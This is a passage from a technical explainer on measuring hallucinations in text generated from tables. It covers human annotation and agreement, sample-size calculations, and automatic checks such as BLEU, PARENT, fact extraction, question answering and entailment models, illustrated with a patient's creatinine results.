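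After annotators mark a text separately, their marks have to be combined. Thomson and Reiter use three annotators per text because they found that five cost much more and made little difference. They first remove trivial differences, such as whether a highlight includes the word "the". They then correct labels that break the written instructions and take the majority view on everything else. They would have preferred the annotators to discuss the remaining disagreements, but this is difficult with crowd workers. For T2R-bench, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators judge each question and passed any disagreement to a senior colleague. This is cheaper than using three people throughout, but it can't catch an error that both annotators missed.

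### How far annotators agree

Good annotators are hard to find. Thomson and Reiter recruited theirs through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and screened candidates by asking them to find at least 70% of the known errors in a text. Of the 18 people who attempted this, 10 made no real effort, four tried and failed, and four passed. Three of those who passed went on to mark 21 basketball reports each. The reports averaged 289 words and took about 25 minutes each to mark. Including fees and screening, the work cost about $30 per report.

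They found 418 errors, about 20 per report. They agreed well on the type of error, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect, but all three gave the same label to only 237 of the errors, or 57%. Among the three most common types of error, they agreed least on wrong words, where all three gave the same label in 29 of 80 cases, partly because words such as "led" have no exact definition.

Most of the disagreement came from oversights. For 103 of the 397 errors with a majority label, one of the annotators marked nothing. On average, an annotator therefore missed about 9% of these errors. The true figure is probably higher, because an error that only one person noticed would not have received a majority label.

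Annotators used the same protocol to mark the 90 reports for Thomson and Reiter's 2021 competition, in which teams tried to find the errors by quicker methods. The 60 reports released for training contained 474 wrong numbers, 334 wrong words, 317 wrong names, 51 context errors, 37 uncheckable claims and one error of another kind. Wrong names were much more common in the last sentence of a report, which usually described the team's next game. That game was not in the data, so the systems guessed the opponent and the day. Annotators who marked only the opening of each report would have missed this pattern.

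A team from Laval University used a cheaper form of human marking. A program highlighted possible errors, and one person then marked the report using the highlights as a guide. On the 30 test reports, this person found 84% of the errors that the full protocol had found, and 88% of the person's marks were correct. The program alone had found 50% of the errors, and two-thirds of its highlights were false alarms, so the person did far more than approve its suggestions. The method was weaker on subtle problems, finding 68% of wrong words and 24% of the claims that were not checkable. It would suit a hospital that worries mainly about wrong numbers rather than invented causes.

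Kasner and Dušek had only one person check each text. They hired 100 crowd workers to mark 20 texts each, for a total of 2,000. The median worker took 47 minutes, or a little over two minutes per text. The workers found errors in 76% to 86% of the texts by the three open models. Using one annotator per text is an efficient way to compare models, because individual oversights affect all of them. But it doesn't measure how often a second person would have agreed, and with so little time per text the workers probably missed some errors.

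Agreement can be very low without strict screening. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had 124 crowd workers mark errors in short promotional texts that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. Two people marked each text. About a fifth of one group's marks matched the other group's in both place and category for the longer descriptions, and about a tenth did for the shorter ones. When only the place had to match, the overlap was about a third.

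Schmidtová and colleagues had run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for careful work, but only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks. Experts reviewed 60 of the marks and found that 32 were not errors. The researchers suspect that workers marked facts as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find them in a long description. The exercise cost almost £800, and they concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and subjective judgements.

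This finding applies only partly to tables. The hotel descriptions were prose, and advertising phrases such as "a local gem" are hard to call true or false. Checking a creatinine result against a four-row table is much easier. But a patient's full record is also long, and an annotator who gives up searching could mark a faithful summary as hallucinated. Requiring annotators to name the row or cell behind each decision would make this mistake easier to catch. Thomson and Reiter expect that testers will have to hire specialists for medical text.

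### How many outputs to mark

Finding no errors in a sample does not mean that the system makes none. If a share p of all outputs contain an error, the chance that 300 independent outputs are all correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A tester who finds no errors in 300 items can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of items gives the approximate upper limit.

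Estimating a rate takes a larger sample than showing that it is low. If p is the expected rate and d the acceptable margin of error, the number of items needed for 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives

n = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 750

Such a sample would contain only about 15 errors, too few to compare categories reliably. Comparing two systems requires an even larger sample. A tester needs about 1,140 items from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%. Both systems should describe the same tables, or one may do better only because its tables were easier.

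Many published comparisons use far fewer. Merimi and colleagues had only 30 outputs in each sample, so the drop in LLaDA's faithfulness after fine-tuning could be due to chance.

These calculations also assume that the items are independent. Ten statements from one summary are not, because a single misread column can make several of them false. If r is the correlation between errors in the same summary, and each summary has m statements, the tester should multiply the sample size by

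1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten statements per summary and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the tester needs about 1,430 statements instead of 750. The tester could instead mark one randomly chosen statement from each of 750 summaries. This requires less marking, but the annotator has to consult a different table for each statement.

Annotators who miss errors also weaken the guarantee. If they catch only 70% of errors, which was Thomson and Reiter's pass mark, then finding none in 300 items shows only that the true error rate is below about 1.4%. Testers can estimate the share of errors that annotators catch by planting known errors among the outputs, as a hospital can do with its clinical reviewers.

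Thomson and Reiter think a system that supports clinical decisions would probably need fewer than 0.001 errors per report. Showing that fewer than one report in 1,000 contains an error would take about 3,000 error-free reports. If each were as long as a basketball report, three annotators would need 3,750 hours to read them, and a hospital would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the model. Few hospitals could do this, so most large tests rely on automatic checkers.

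## Matching the text against table cells

The simplest automatic checks compare words and numbers. For example, a program can flag every number in a summary that doesn't appear in the table. This would catch "creatinine was 140 on 17 March", but "creatinine was 131 on 24 March" would pass, because 131 is in the table, one row up. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers by AI research agents, warns that such checks miss the errors that matter most, which are real values attached to the wrong thing.

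### Word overlap with a reference text

BLEU scores a text by how many of its words and phrases also occur in the reference text. It takes every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words and calculates the share of each length that the reference contains. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, then

BLEU = B × ⁴√(p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)

B lowers the score of a text that is shorter than the reference, and is otherwise 1.

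In this example, the reference text is "Creatinine was above the limit on 17 March and 24 March". One system writes the false sentence "Creatinine was below the limit on 17 March and 24 March", and another writes the true sentence "The results of 17 March and 24 March were too high". All three sentences have 11 words, so B is 1.

| Length of run | False sentence | True sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10/11 | 6/11 |
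| 2 words | 8/10 | 4/10 |
| 3 words | 6/9 | 3/9 |
| 4 words | 5/8 | 2/8 |
| BLEU | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The false sentence scores twice as high because it differs from the reference by only one word. Dhingra and colleagues give a similar example with three made-up descriptions of the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The one that wrongly says he played in the Grateful Dead scores 0.79, and the two accurate ones score 0.71 and 0.73.

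BLEU also gives low scores to correct text that is worded differently from the reference. In *From Table to Cell* (2026), which tests a system that answers questions about tables, a judge model accepted 43.8% of the answers as correct even though their BLEU scores were below 0.05.

Developers often use such scores to choose between versions of a system, which can make them choose the wrong one. Dhingra and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare descriptions of 1,100 WikiBio tables and ranked the systems by how often workers preferred them. Across 13 versions of one generator, BLEU's correlation with the workers' scores was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. ROUGE, another measure of overlap, had a correlation of −0.59, so a developer who picked the version with the best ROUGE score would probably have picked a poor one. The workers judged fluency and coverage as well as faithfulness,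 so these figures don't measure faithfulness alone.

BLEU remains popular anyway. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 110 papers from two conferences in 2023, most of them on tasks other than describing data. They counted 95 uses of BLEU and six of PARENT, a score that also takes the table into account. Researchers gave no reason for choosing 77% of the automatic scores they used.

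### Higher BLEU with less support from the table

In the October 2026 study by Merimi and colleagues, the diffusion model LLaDA described 500 ToTTo tables, with up to ten sample tables and descriptions in the prompt to imitate. Most of the rise in BLEU and the fall in faithfulness came with the first example. In the full results, BLEU runs from 0 to 100, and entailment is the average probability, estimated by an entailment model, that the table supports the description.

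| Examples in the prompt | BLEU | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 |

Some of the sample descriptions include facts missing from the highlighted cells that LLaDA received, so they may have taught the model to invent facts, as WikiBio's references do. In one case, the cells contained the year 1987, the film *Irupatham Noottandu* and the role Sagar Alias Jacky. The reference text also names the actor, Mohanlal, who isn't in the cells. With five examples in the prompt, LLaDA wrote that Sivaji Ganesan played the role. An invented name lowers the BLEU score only slightly if the rest of the sentence resembles the reference.

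Fine-tuning had a similar effect. With one example in the prompt, the fine-tuned LLaDA reached the highest BLEU score in the study, 24.2, but its entailment score was 0.36, compared with 0.62 for the original model with the same prompt.

The study's models are small, from 117 million to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently to examples. With only 30 hand-marked outputs per model, LLaDA's 47% for faithfulness has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The published marking categories cover at most 64% of GPT-Neo's outputs. All the hand-marked outputs came from prompts with three examples, so nobody confirmed by hand that LLaDA was more faithful without examples. The evidence for the fall in faithfulness therefore comes from the entailment model, which also makes mistakes.

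### Credit for words in the table

Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT for data whose reference texts contain extra facts. Like BLEU, it looks at runs of one to four words, but a run can earn credit from the table as well as from the reference. For runs of a given length, precision is

P = Σ [m(g) + (1 − m(g)) × w(g)] / N

The sum covers all N runs in the generated text. For each run g, m(g) is 1 if the reference contains it and 0 if not, and w(g) is the share of its words that appear anywhere in the table, including the column headings. A run from the reference therefore earns full credit, and any other run earns credit for its table words. (When a text repeats a run more often than the reference does, the extra copies earn only w(g).)

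Recall has two parts:

R = R_ref^(1−λ) × R_table^λ

R_ref is the share of the reference's runs that the text reproduces, with each run weighted by w(g) so facts missing from the table count for little. R_table is the average share of each cell's words that appear in the text in the right order. λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the table counts. The final score is 2PR / (P + R).

Here is the calculation for single words only, with λ at 0.5. The reference is "Creatinine was 131 after surgery", and the system writes "Creatinine was 131 on 17 March". The first three words are in the reference, "17" and "March" are in the table, and "on" is in neither:

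P = 5/6 ≈ 0.833

With the reference alone, precision would have been 3/6. In the reference, only "creatinine" and "131" are table words, and the system used both, so R_ref is 1. The unsupported "after surgery" does no harm. The table has 12 cells. The text fully matches "131" and "17 March", and half matches the other three dates because they also contain "March":

R_table = (1 + 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 12 ≈ 0.292

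R = √(1 × 0.292) ≈ 0.540

PARENT = 2 × 0.833 × 0.540 / (0.833 + 0.540) ≈ 0.66

The false sentence "Creatinine was 131 on 24 March" would also have scored 0.66, because "24" is in the table just as "17" is, and PARENT doesn't check whether the date and the result come from the same row. Matching longer runs of words doesn't help, since "24 March" scores as high as "17 March".

PARENT works better when an error brings in words from outside the table. It gives the Grateful Dead sentence 0.76 and the two accurate ones 0.82 and 0.84. Across the 13 versions of the generator, its correlation with the workers' scores was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for BLEU. But when Dhingra and colleagues compared individual pairs of descriptions, PARENT gave the higher score to the one the worker preferred only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. Only one worker judged each pair,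 so some of the disagreement may come from the workers' own inconsistency. Even so, PARENT is better suited to ranking systems than to deciding whether a particular patient's summary is safe.

PARENT also gives a higher score to a text that mentions more of the table, which is wrong when the task is to describe particular cells. *ToTTo* (2020) changes the formula so that only the highlighted cells count towards R_table.

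### Extracting facts and looking them up

A check that notices the wrong date has to work out what each number refers to. Slot error rate does this for simple data with a fixed set of attributes, or slots, such as a restaurant's price range and location. A program searches the text for phrases that express each slot and compares them with the data:

Slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong) / total slots

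If a text should report all four creatinine results but writes 79 for 97 and leaves out 118, its slot error rate is (0 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 50%. A tester should still report the omissions separately.

Dušek and colleagues used a script of this kind to correct the E2E restaurant data and checked its accuracy by hand. It misjudged 39 of 200 human-written descriptions but made only two mistakes on 400 generated ones, because generators mostly repeat common phrasings. Such a script is hard to beat on data like this, but somebody has to write the phrases for each slot. That is feasible for eight restaurant attributes but impractical for Wikipedia tables, which can have any heading. The script also can't detect an invented fact about something that has no slot.

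Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, trained a model to do the extraction instead. Their method takes a sentence from a basketball report, such as "The Atlanta Hawks defeated the Miami Heat, 103-95", and pairs each name with each number. A neural network then predicts how the two are related, or that they aren't. For "Miami Heat" and "95", it should predict points. The program looks in the table to see whether Miami scored 95 points. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) writes the resulting score as

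Precision = |extracted facts ∩ table facts| / |extracted facts|

The extractor can be trained without hand-labelled examples. When a name and number in a human-written report match an entry in the table, the entry's type serves as the label.

A template-based system scored 99% for precision and 6.9 for BLEU, while the best neural system scored 71% for precision and 14.5 for BLEU. A developer who relied on BLEU would have chosen the system with far more errors. Human-written reports scored only 92% for precision, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes by the extractor.

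A bigger problem is that the extractor misses facts. It recovered only about 60% of those it should have found, and a false claim it misses can't lower the score. Thomson and Reiter ran an extended version on their hand-marked basketball reports. It found 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names but can't report any other kind of error, so it caught about a quarter of all the errors in those reports. Only 57% of the number errors it reported were real. It missed a false half-time score and a claim that a player had scored 37 points over two games, when he had scored 33, because neither total was in its data. Other researchers had reported precision above 90% with this method, but that is much less reassuring when the extractor misses most of the errors.

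Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by having the generator record where each number came from. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), the software that displays the text marks a number as verified only if the number is linked to a specific entry in the data and passes fixed checks. The checks don't cover the words around the number, so the 131 in "Creatinine fell to 131 on 17 March" could be marked as verified even if the level had risen.

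### Asking questions about the data

Question-answering checks work without a list of relations. *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) uses one model to write questions and another to answer them. When the questions come from the generated text, the second model answers them from the data, and a missing or different answer suggests a hallucination. When the questions come from the data, the second model answers them from the text, and a missing answer suggests an omission. The method compares answers by meaning, so "French" can match "France".

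In one example, the data include James Craig Watson's discovery of the asteroid 101 Helena and his death from peritonitis, but the generated text adds that he died in California. The data don't include where he died, so the text scores 0 on that question. The developer can also see which claim failed, which a BLEU or PARENT score does not show.

On WebNLG, the method's correlation with human ratings of meaning was 0.74, compared with 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. On WikiBio, whose tables are much larger, the figures were only 0.18, 0.10 and 0.08. Part of the reason may be that Rebuffel and colleagues made their training questions from the reference texts, so the answering model may have learned to answer questions whose answers aren't in WikiBio's infoboxes.

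*MM-ReportBench* (2026) applies the idea to calculated figures. A language model turns each numerical claim in a report into a question, and three others write database queries to answer it. The claim passes if at least two of them agree within 1%. That tolerance suits a rounded sales figure better than a laboratory result. A creatinine level of 110 is within the normal range and 111 is above it, but a report that gave one instead of the other would pass.

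### Labelling each fact

A newer metric, XQDT, does the comparison in one step. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, fine-tuned language models to read a set of triples beside a text and label each triple correct, incorrect or omitted. The model also lists any extra facts in the text. The labels give two scores:

Precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

Recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

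One example has five triples about Marie Curie. The text gets her birth year, her field and her discovery of radium right, but gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw and leaves out the year she died. It also mentions her move to Paris and her husband, neither of which is in the data. Precision is 3 / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5, and recall is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. A doctor could use such a list of errors directly, because it separates contradictions, unsupported additions and omissions.

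To train the models, the researchers introduced errors into matching data and text by adding, removing or changing facts. The best version, based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, had a rank correlation of about 0.89 with human scores for precision and recall on one set of WebNLG texts. On the same texts, the correlation was about 0.6 for Data-QuestEval and about 0.8 for GPT-5.1 prompted to apply the same labels. But on individual texts from a different WebNLG evaluation, the same version of XQDT reached only 0.63 for the combined score, about the same as Data-QuestEval.

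XQDT is weakest at detecting unsupported additions. For the other labels, the model can copy a triple from the data, but for an added fact it has to compose one from the text. On generated restaurant descriptions, it found only 23% of the texts that people had labelled as containing added information, and 76% of the texts it flagged did not have that label. These human labels are poor evidence, because the annotators agreed little more often than chance. Still, a hospital that worries about invented causes shouldn't rely on XQDT to find them.

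### Statements with nothing to look up

All of these methods work best when a sentence restates a cell. Chen and colleagues illustrate this limit with their medal table. "Canada obtained 3 gold medals" yields the fact (Canada, gold, 3), which matches a cell. "Canada obtained the most gold medals" is also true, but it contains no value to pair with Canada, so the extractor returns nothing. A checker has to compare all three countries to confirm the sentence.

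Even when the extractor finds a pair, the lookup sometimes gives the wrong verdict. For example, "Colombia has 4 medals in total" yields (Colombia, medals, 4). The sentence is true because Colombia won one gold, three silver and no bronze, but the check rejects it because the total isn't in any cell.

Extraction precision counts only extracted facts, so sentences that yield none can also inflate a system's score. A report with two correct surface statements and eight false claims about who won the most or fewest medals could score 100%. PARENT can't distinguish "most" from "fewest" either, because neither word is in the table and both get the same credit. A question-answering check can include a question about which country won the most gold medals, but the answering model has to compare the rows itself and may make the same mistake as the generator.

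## Checking whether the table entails the sentence

Some checkers use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes the whole sentence and the whole table and estimates whether the table entails the sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the table is. These models can assess a claim such as "Canada won the most gold medals", which a lookup can't confirm because no single cell contains that fact. They need neither a reference text nor a list of relations to look for, but they return only a probability, without any reasoning that a tester could inspect.

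### How an entailment model reaches a verdict

Developers train an NLI model on pairs of texts that people have labeled. The model treats the first text, the premise, as true and classifies the second, the hypothesis, as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The premise "The patient is 70 years old" entails "The patient is over 65" and contradicts "The patient is a child". "The patient is retired" is neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise. When the premise is a table, the three labels correspond to a faithful statement, a contradiction and an unsupported addition.

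The usual starting point is a language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. Developers add a small network that gives each label a score, then adjust the whole model to reduce its loss on the labelled pairs:

Loss = −log P(correct label)

A model's loss on a pair is 0.11 if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives that label a probability of 0.1.

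To check a sentence about the creatinine table, a tester uses the linearised table as the premise and the generated sentence as the hypothesis, such as "Creatinine was above the limit on two of the four dates". Suppose the model gives entailment a score of 2.0, neutral 0.9 and contradiction 0.2. It turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(entailment) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.9 + e^0.2) = 7.39 / 11.07 ≈ 0.67

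The sentence is true, but it passes only with the threshold at 0.5 and fails with it at 0.7. No step in this calculation compares 131 and 118 with 110 or counts the results above the limit. The model can reject "three of the four dates" only if it has learned in training something that works like counting.

### Testing in both directions

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used a ready-made NLI model to find both hallucinations and omissions. The model, a later variant of BERT called RoBERTa, was trained on pairs of ordinary texts. A simple template first turns each triple into a sentence. To find hallucinations, the program uses all the facts as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. To find omissions, it uses the text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. A check passes if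 entailment is the most probable of the three labels.

In their example, the data contain two facts: Blue Spice is a pub, and it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
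| Generated text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Passes |
| Both facts | The generated text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Hallucination |

All three verdicts are right, but two of them rest on the wrong label. The data contain nothing about children, so that claim is an unsupported addition, and "neutral" should have scored highest. "Neutral" should also have scored highest for the missing pub. A tester can use the model to find a faulty text but shouldn't rely on it to separate contradictions from additions.

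The omission check assumes that the text should report every fact. For a summary, Dušek and Kasner suggest checking only for hallucinations, or checking the text against only the facts it was supposed to include. A hospital could use its list of essential facts as those facts.

The NLI method agreed with crowd workers on whether a text was faulty in 77.5% of WebNLG cases, and with the slot-matching script in 93.3% of cases on the E2E restaurant descriptions. The researchers examined 100 disagreements from each dataset. On WebNLG, the method was right in 42 and the crowd workers in 51. On E2E, the method was right in 45 and the script in 34. The method's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than the raw agreement, although nobody checked the cases where the two agreed and both could have been wrong.

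A better test used 400 generated restaurant descriptions that experts had marked. The published rates imply that the method missed two of the 38 faulty texts and raised seven false alarms. The script made only two mistakes on the same texts, but the NLI method took much less work to set up, needing just eight short templates. The wording of those templates matters a great deal, since replacing them with one universal template, "The [relation] of [subject] is [value]", raised the number of false alarms from seven to 66.

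The method also did much worse on varied language. On 200 descriptions written by people, it was right only about 70% of the time, again behind the script. Some of its mistakes came from overly literal readings, such as treating "adult only" as a hallucination when the data listed a restaurant as not family-friendly. But it also flagged phrases such as "with full service", which the script ignored.

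In these datasets, each text restates a few facts, so the results give little idea of how an NLI model would handle counts and rankings.

### Table-BERT and the NLI-Acc score

*TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) collected about 118,000 statements on 16,000 Wikipedia tables to train models on statements that need inference. Crowd workers wrote true statements, either simple ones about a single row or complex ones about several rows. Workers then rewrote true statements as false ones, keeping the length and style and avoiding obvious changes such as adding "not". This stopped a model from spotting the false statements by their wording. BERT trained on the statements without the tables was right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

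Table-BERT reads a linearised table followed by a statement and returns the probability that the table entails the statement. The form of linearisation made a large difference to accuracy. Accuracy was 50.4% when the program joined the cells with separators, 57.0% when it used a template to write them as rough sentences column by column, and 65.1% when it did so row by row ("row one's game is 51; the date is February"). BERT had been trained on ordinary prose, which is probably why it performed better when the table resembled prose.

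Even the best version scored 79.1% on simple statements and 58.2% on complex ones. People scored 92.1% on a smaller mixed set.

For LogicNLG, Chen and colleagues turned Table-BERT into a score for generators. If a generator writes N sentences, and sentence sᵢ describes table Tᵢ, then

NLI-Acc = (number of sentences with P(entailed | Tᵢ, sᵢ) > 0.5) / N

| Generator | NLI-Acc (%) |
|---|---|
| Four small networks without earlier language training | 56.8 to 57.3 |
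| BERT, smaller version | 68.1 |
| GPT-2, small | 68.7 |
| GPT-2, small, writing a template first | 72.2 |
| BERT, larger version | 73.9 |
| GPT-2, medium | 74.6 |
| GPT-2, medium, writing a template first | 76.4 |

The order is plausible, and Chen and colleagues found that it broadly matched human judgement. But the scores are far too high, since human judges accepted only about a fifth of the best system's sentences. A checker that guessed at random would accept half the sentences, so a score of 56.8% is hardly evidence of faithfulness. LogicNLG's sentences also come from the complex part of TabFact, so the relevant accuracy for Table-BERT is closer to 58% than 65%.

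The researchers acknowledge that NLI-Acc can't measure the true share of entailed sentences. They also note that it is more sensitive to errors in meaning than to errors in calculation, so they report SP-Acc alongside it.

### Stronger checkers and lower scores

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2022) found Table-BERT "overly positive" when they tested PLoG, their training method for generators. They kept NLI-Acc for comparison with older work and added two scores from stronger models. TAPAS-Acc uses TAPAS, which is right on 81.0% of TabFact's test statements, and TAPEX-Acc uses TAPEX, which is right on 84.2%.

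TAPAS is a version of BERT that also receives information about each word's position. In the creatinine table, the number 131 would have markers for its row, its column and its rank among the creatinine results. Eisenschlos, Krichene and Müller (2020), in *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training*, trained TAPAS on millions of automatically generated statements before applying it to TabFact. Some were Wikipedia sentences in which a program had swapped one name for another from the same column. Others were calculations such as "The sum of Earnings when Country is Australia is 2,909,311".

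*TAPEX* instead trained a language model to imitate a database. Given tables and SQL queries, the model learned to produce the answers that a real database would return. Because it predicts an answer rather than running the query, it can still miscount.

Older generators scored much lower under the new checkers. The small GPT-2 from the LogicNLG study scored 68.7% under NLI-Acc, but 46.0% under TAPEX-Acc and 45.5% under TAPAS-Acc. Liu and colleagues also had three people grade 200 sentences from each of their newer generators, using LogicNLG's four grades. T5 and BART are language models from before the era of chatbots.

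| Generator | NLI-Acc | TAPAS-Acc | TAPEX-Acc | Fully correct, by majority of graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 80.4 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 40.5 |
| T5-base with PLoG training | 85.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 40.0 |
| T5-large | 85.9 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 55.0 |
| T5-large with PLoG training | 89.0 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 66.0 |
| BART-large | 85.4 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 49.5 |
| BART-large with PLoG training | 88.9 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 67.5 |

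Table-BERT accepted about twice as many of T5-base's sentences as the graders did. TAPEX was much closer, but a developer with only the automatic scores would still have reported a clear improvement from PLoG training that the graders did not find. The training raised T5-base's TAPEX score by 9.3 points, while the share of sentences that people judged correct went from 40.5% to 40.0%.

With only 200 sentences per model, the difference between the two human figures has a margin of error of almost 10 points, so a real gain of several points could have gone unnoticed. For the two larger generators, both the human and TAPEX scores were higher with PLoG training. A more serious problem is that TAPEX scores exceeded the human figures by anywhere from 6 to 22 points, so subtracting a fixed amount from every TAPEX score wouldn't correct them.

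In *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the same scores on larger models. Their raters marked each LogicNLG sentence as faithful or not.

| Generator | NLI-Acc | TAPEX-Acc | Faithful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 writing a template first | 71.4 | 43.8 | 54 |
| Vicuna 13B, with two examples | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71 |
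| Llama 2 70B, with two examples | 52.4 | 52.4 | 79 |
| GPT-4, without examples | 90.4 | 91.0 | 90 |

Table-BERT gave GPT-2 and Vicuna identical scores, although people found Vicuna much more faithful. Table-BERT is usually too lenient, but people accepted 79% of Llama 2's sentences, while Table-BERT and TAPEX each rejected almost half. TAPEX also looks stricter here than in the PLoG study, partly because the raters here were more generous. They judged 77% of a PLoG model's sentences faithful, a higher share than the PLoG study's graders accepted from any version of the model. Whether a checker is too lenient or too strict therefore depends partly on the human standard it is compared with.

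Zhao and colleagues suspect that TAPAS and TAPEX have adapted too closely to TabFact. People wrote TabFact's false statements by slightly editing true ones. A checker could be very good at spotting these edits and still miss the mistakes a generator can make, such as misreading a heading or confusing two rows.

Results on newer tables raise the same suspicion. Onderková and colleagues had six models describe Wikipedia tables from early 2025 as well as the older LogicNLG tables. TAPEX mostly gave lower scores to descriptions of the new tables. But when the new tables covered the same mix of subjects as the old ones, human annotators found fewer errors in the descriptions of the new tables, partly because the models had written simpler sentences. The checkers' scores barely correlated with the annotators' judgments. A fall in TAPEX-Acc on a hospital's own tables could therefore simply mean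 that those tables differ from the checker's training data.

### Setting the threshold

Table-BERT's threshold of 0.5 is a natural default if wrongly accepting a sentence is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. In a patient's summary, accepting a false statement is usually worse, so a hospital might require a score of 0.9 and have staff read every sentence that scores lower. The staff would then have more to read, because more true sentences would fail. The tester should choose the threshold using sentences that people have already labeled, and keep those sentences out of the final test.

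Averaging the probabilities avoids a threshold but doesn't measure the share of sentences that pass. Merimi and colleagues used an average to track LLaDA's faithfulness. Suppose a checker gives three sentences from one generator probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, and gives three from another 0.60 each. The first generator has the higher average, 0.67 to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the second scores better because all three of its sentences pass, compared with two of the first's. Neither score measures how many sentences are actually true.

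### Choosing how much of the table to use

BERT-based checkers can typically read at most 512 word pieces, each a short word or part of a longer one. An average TabFact table has 14 rows, five or six columns and about two words per cell, or roughly 160 words. The largest T2R-bench tables have more than 50,000 cells, so even one piece per cell would be almost a hundred times the limit.

Table-BERT saves space by keeping only the columns that contain something the statement mentions. A program finds these columns by matching words in the statement with words in the cells. When Chen and colleagues checked 100 of TabFact's statements by hand, the program had made all the right matches in only 58%. The program would have trouble with "Kidney function was abnormal twice", because none of these words appears in a cell of the creatinine table.

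Eisenschlos and colleagues use a less restrictive method. Their program ranks the columns by how many words they share with the statement, then adds them in that order until it reaches the input limit. Cutting the limit from 512 word pieces to 256 doubled the speed and lowered accuracy only from 78.8% to 78.1%. Using 128 throughout lowered it to 72.7%.

Removing rows is riskier than removing columns. If the creatinine table loses its row for 17 March, the false claim "The highest result was 118" becomes true of the rows that remain. A checker needs every row to check a total or to judge words such as "highest", "only" and "most". Removing rows is safe only when the claim concerns particular rows, such as the one for a named date.

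When a table is still too long, TAPAS shortens the text inside the cells. It keeps the first piece of every cell, then the second, and so on until it reaches the limit. This works well enough for long names, but BERT splits many numbers into pieces, so a large amount of money could lose its last digits. For a financial table that is still too long, it would be safer for the program to give no verdict.

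### Checking sentences or single claims

In TabFact, a statement is false if any part of it is. "Creatinine peaked at 131 on 17 March and was back to normal a week later" is therefore false, since 118 is still above the limit. But a checker that reads the whole sentence returns one probability, which the correct first half may raise. Checking the two claims separately avoids this and shows the reader where the error is. Ayadi and colleagues checked claims this way in their study of menstrual-health summaries.

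Each claim has to make sense by itself. "It was back to normal a week later" is impossible to judge unless the program replaces "it" with "creatinine" and "a week later" with "on 24 March". A mistake at this stage can turn a true sentence into a false claim, or the reverse.

Splitting also multiplies the chances of a false alarm. Suppose a checker correctly accepts 95% of true claims, and a summary contains ten claims, all true. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole summary passes is

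0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Four out of ten perfect summaries would then go to a person for review. This may be acceptable if the hospital only needs to find doubtful statements, because the reviewer can go straight to the flagged claim. But reporting that 40% of the summaries contained hallucinations would be misleading.

### Numbers and ranks

Eisenschlos and colleagues used keywords to sort TabFact statements by the kind of inference they need. These are the results for a smaller version of TAPAS:

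| Kind of statement | Share of statements (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives, such as "highest" | 13.4 | 79.6 |
| Totals, counts and other aggregations | 11.6 | 71.1 |
| Comparisons | 10.4 | 72.3 |
| Negations | 3.3 | 72.6 |
| More than one of these | 9.2 | 72.0 |
| Everything else | 51.9 | 82.6 |

TAPAS did better on superlatives than on the other kinds of inference, probably because it receives the rank of each number in its column. These ranks are less useful for deciding whether creatinine was above the limit, which requires comparing numbers in two columns. The model still misjudged some superlatives, including a statement that the tennis player Carlos Moya "won the most tournaments with two wins". It also failed on "The total number of bronze medals were half of the total number of medals", which takes two sums and a division.

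Liu and colleagues give their generators results calculated in advance, which could help a checker too. If a hospital added a column showing whether each creatinine result is above the limit, the checker would only have to count the entries marked "yes".

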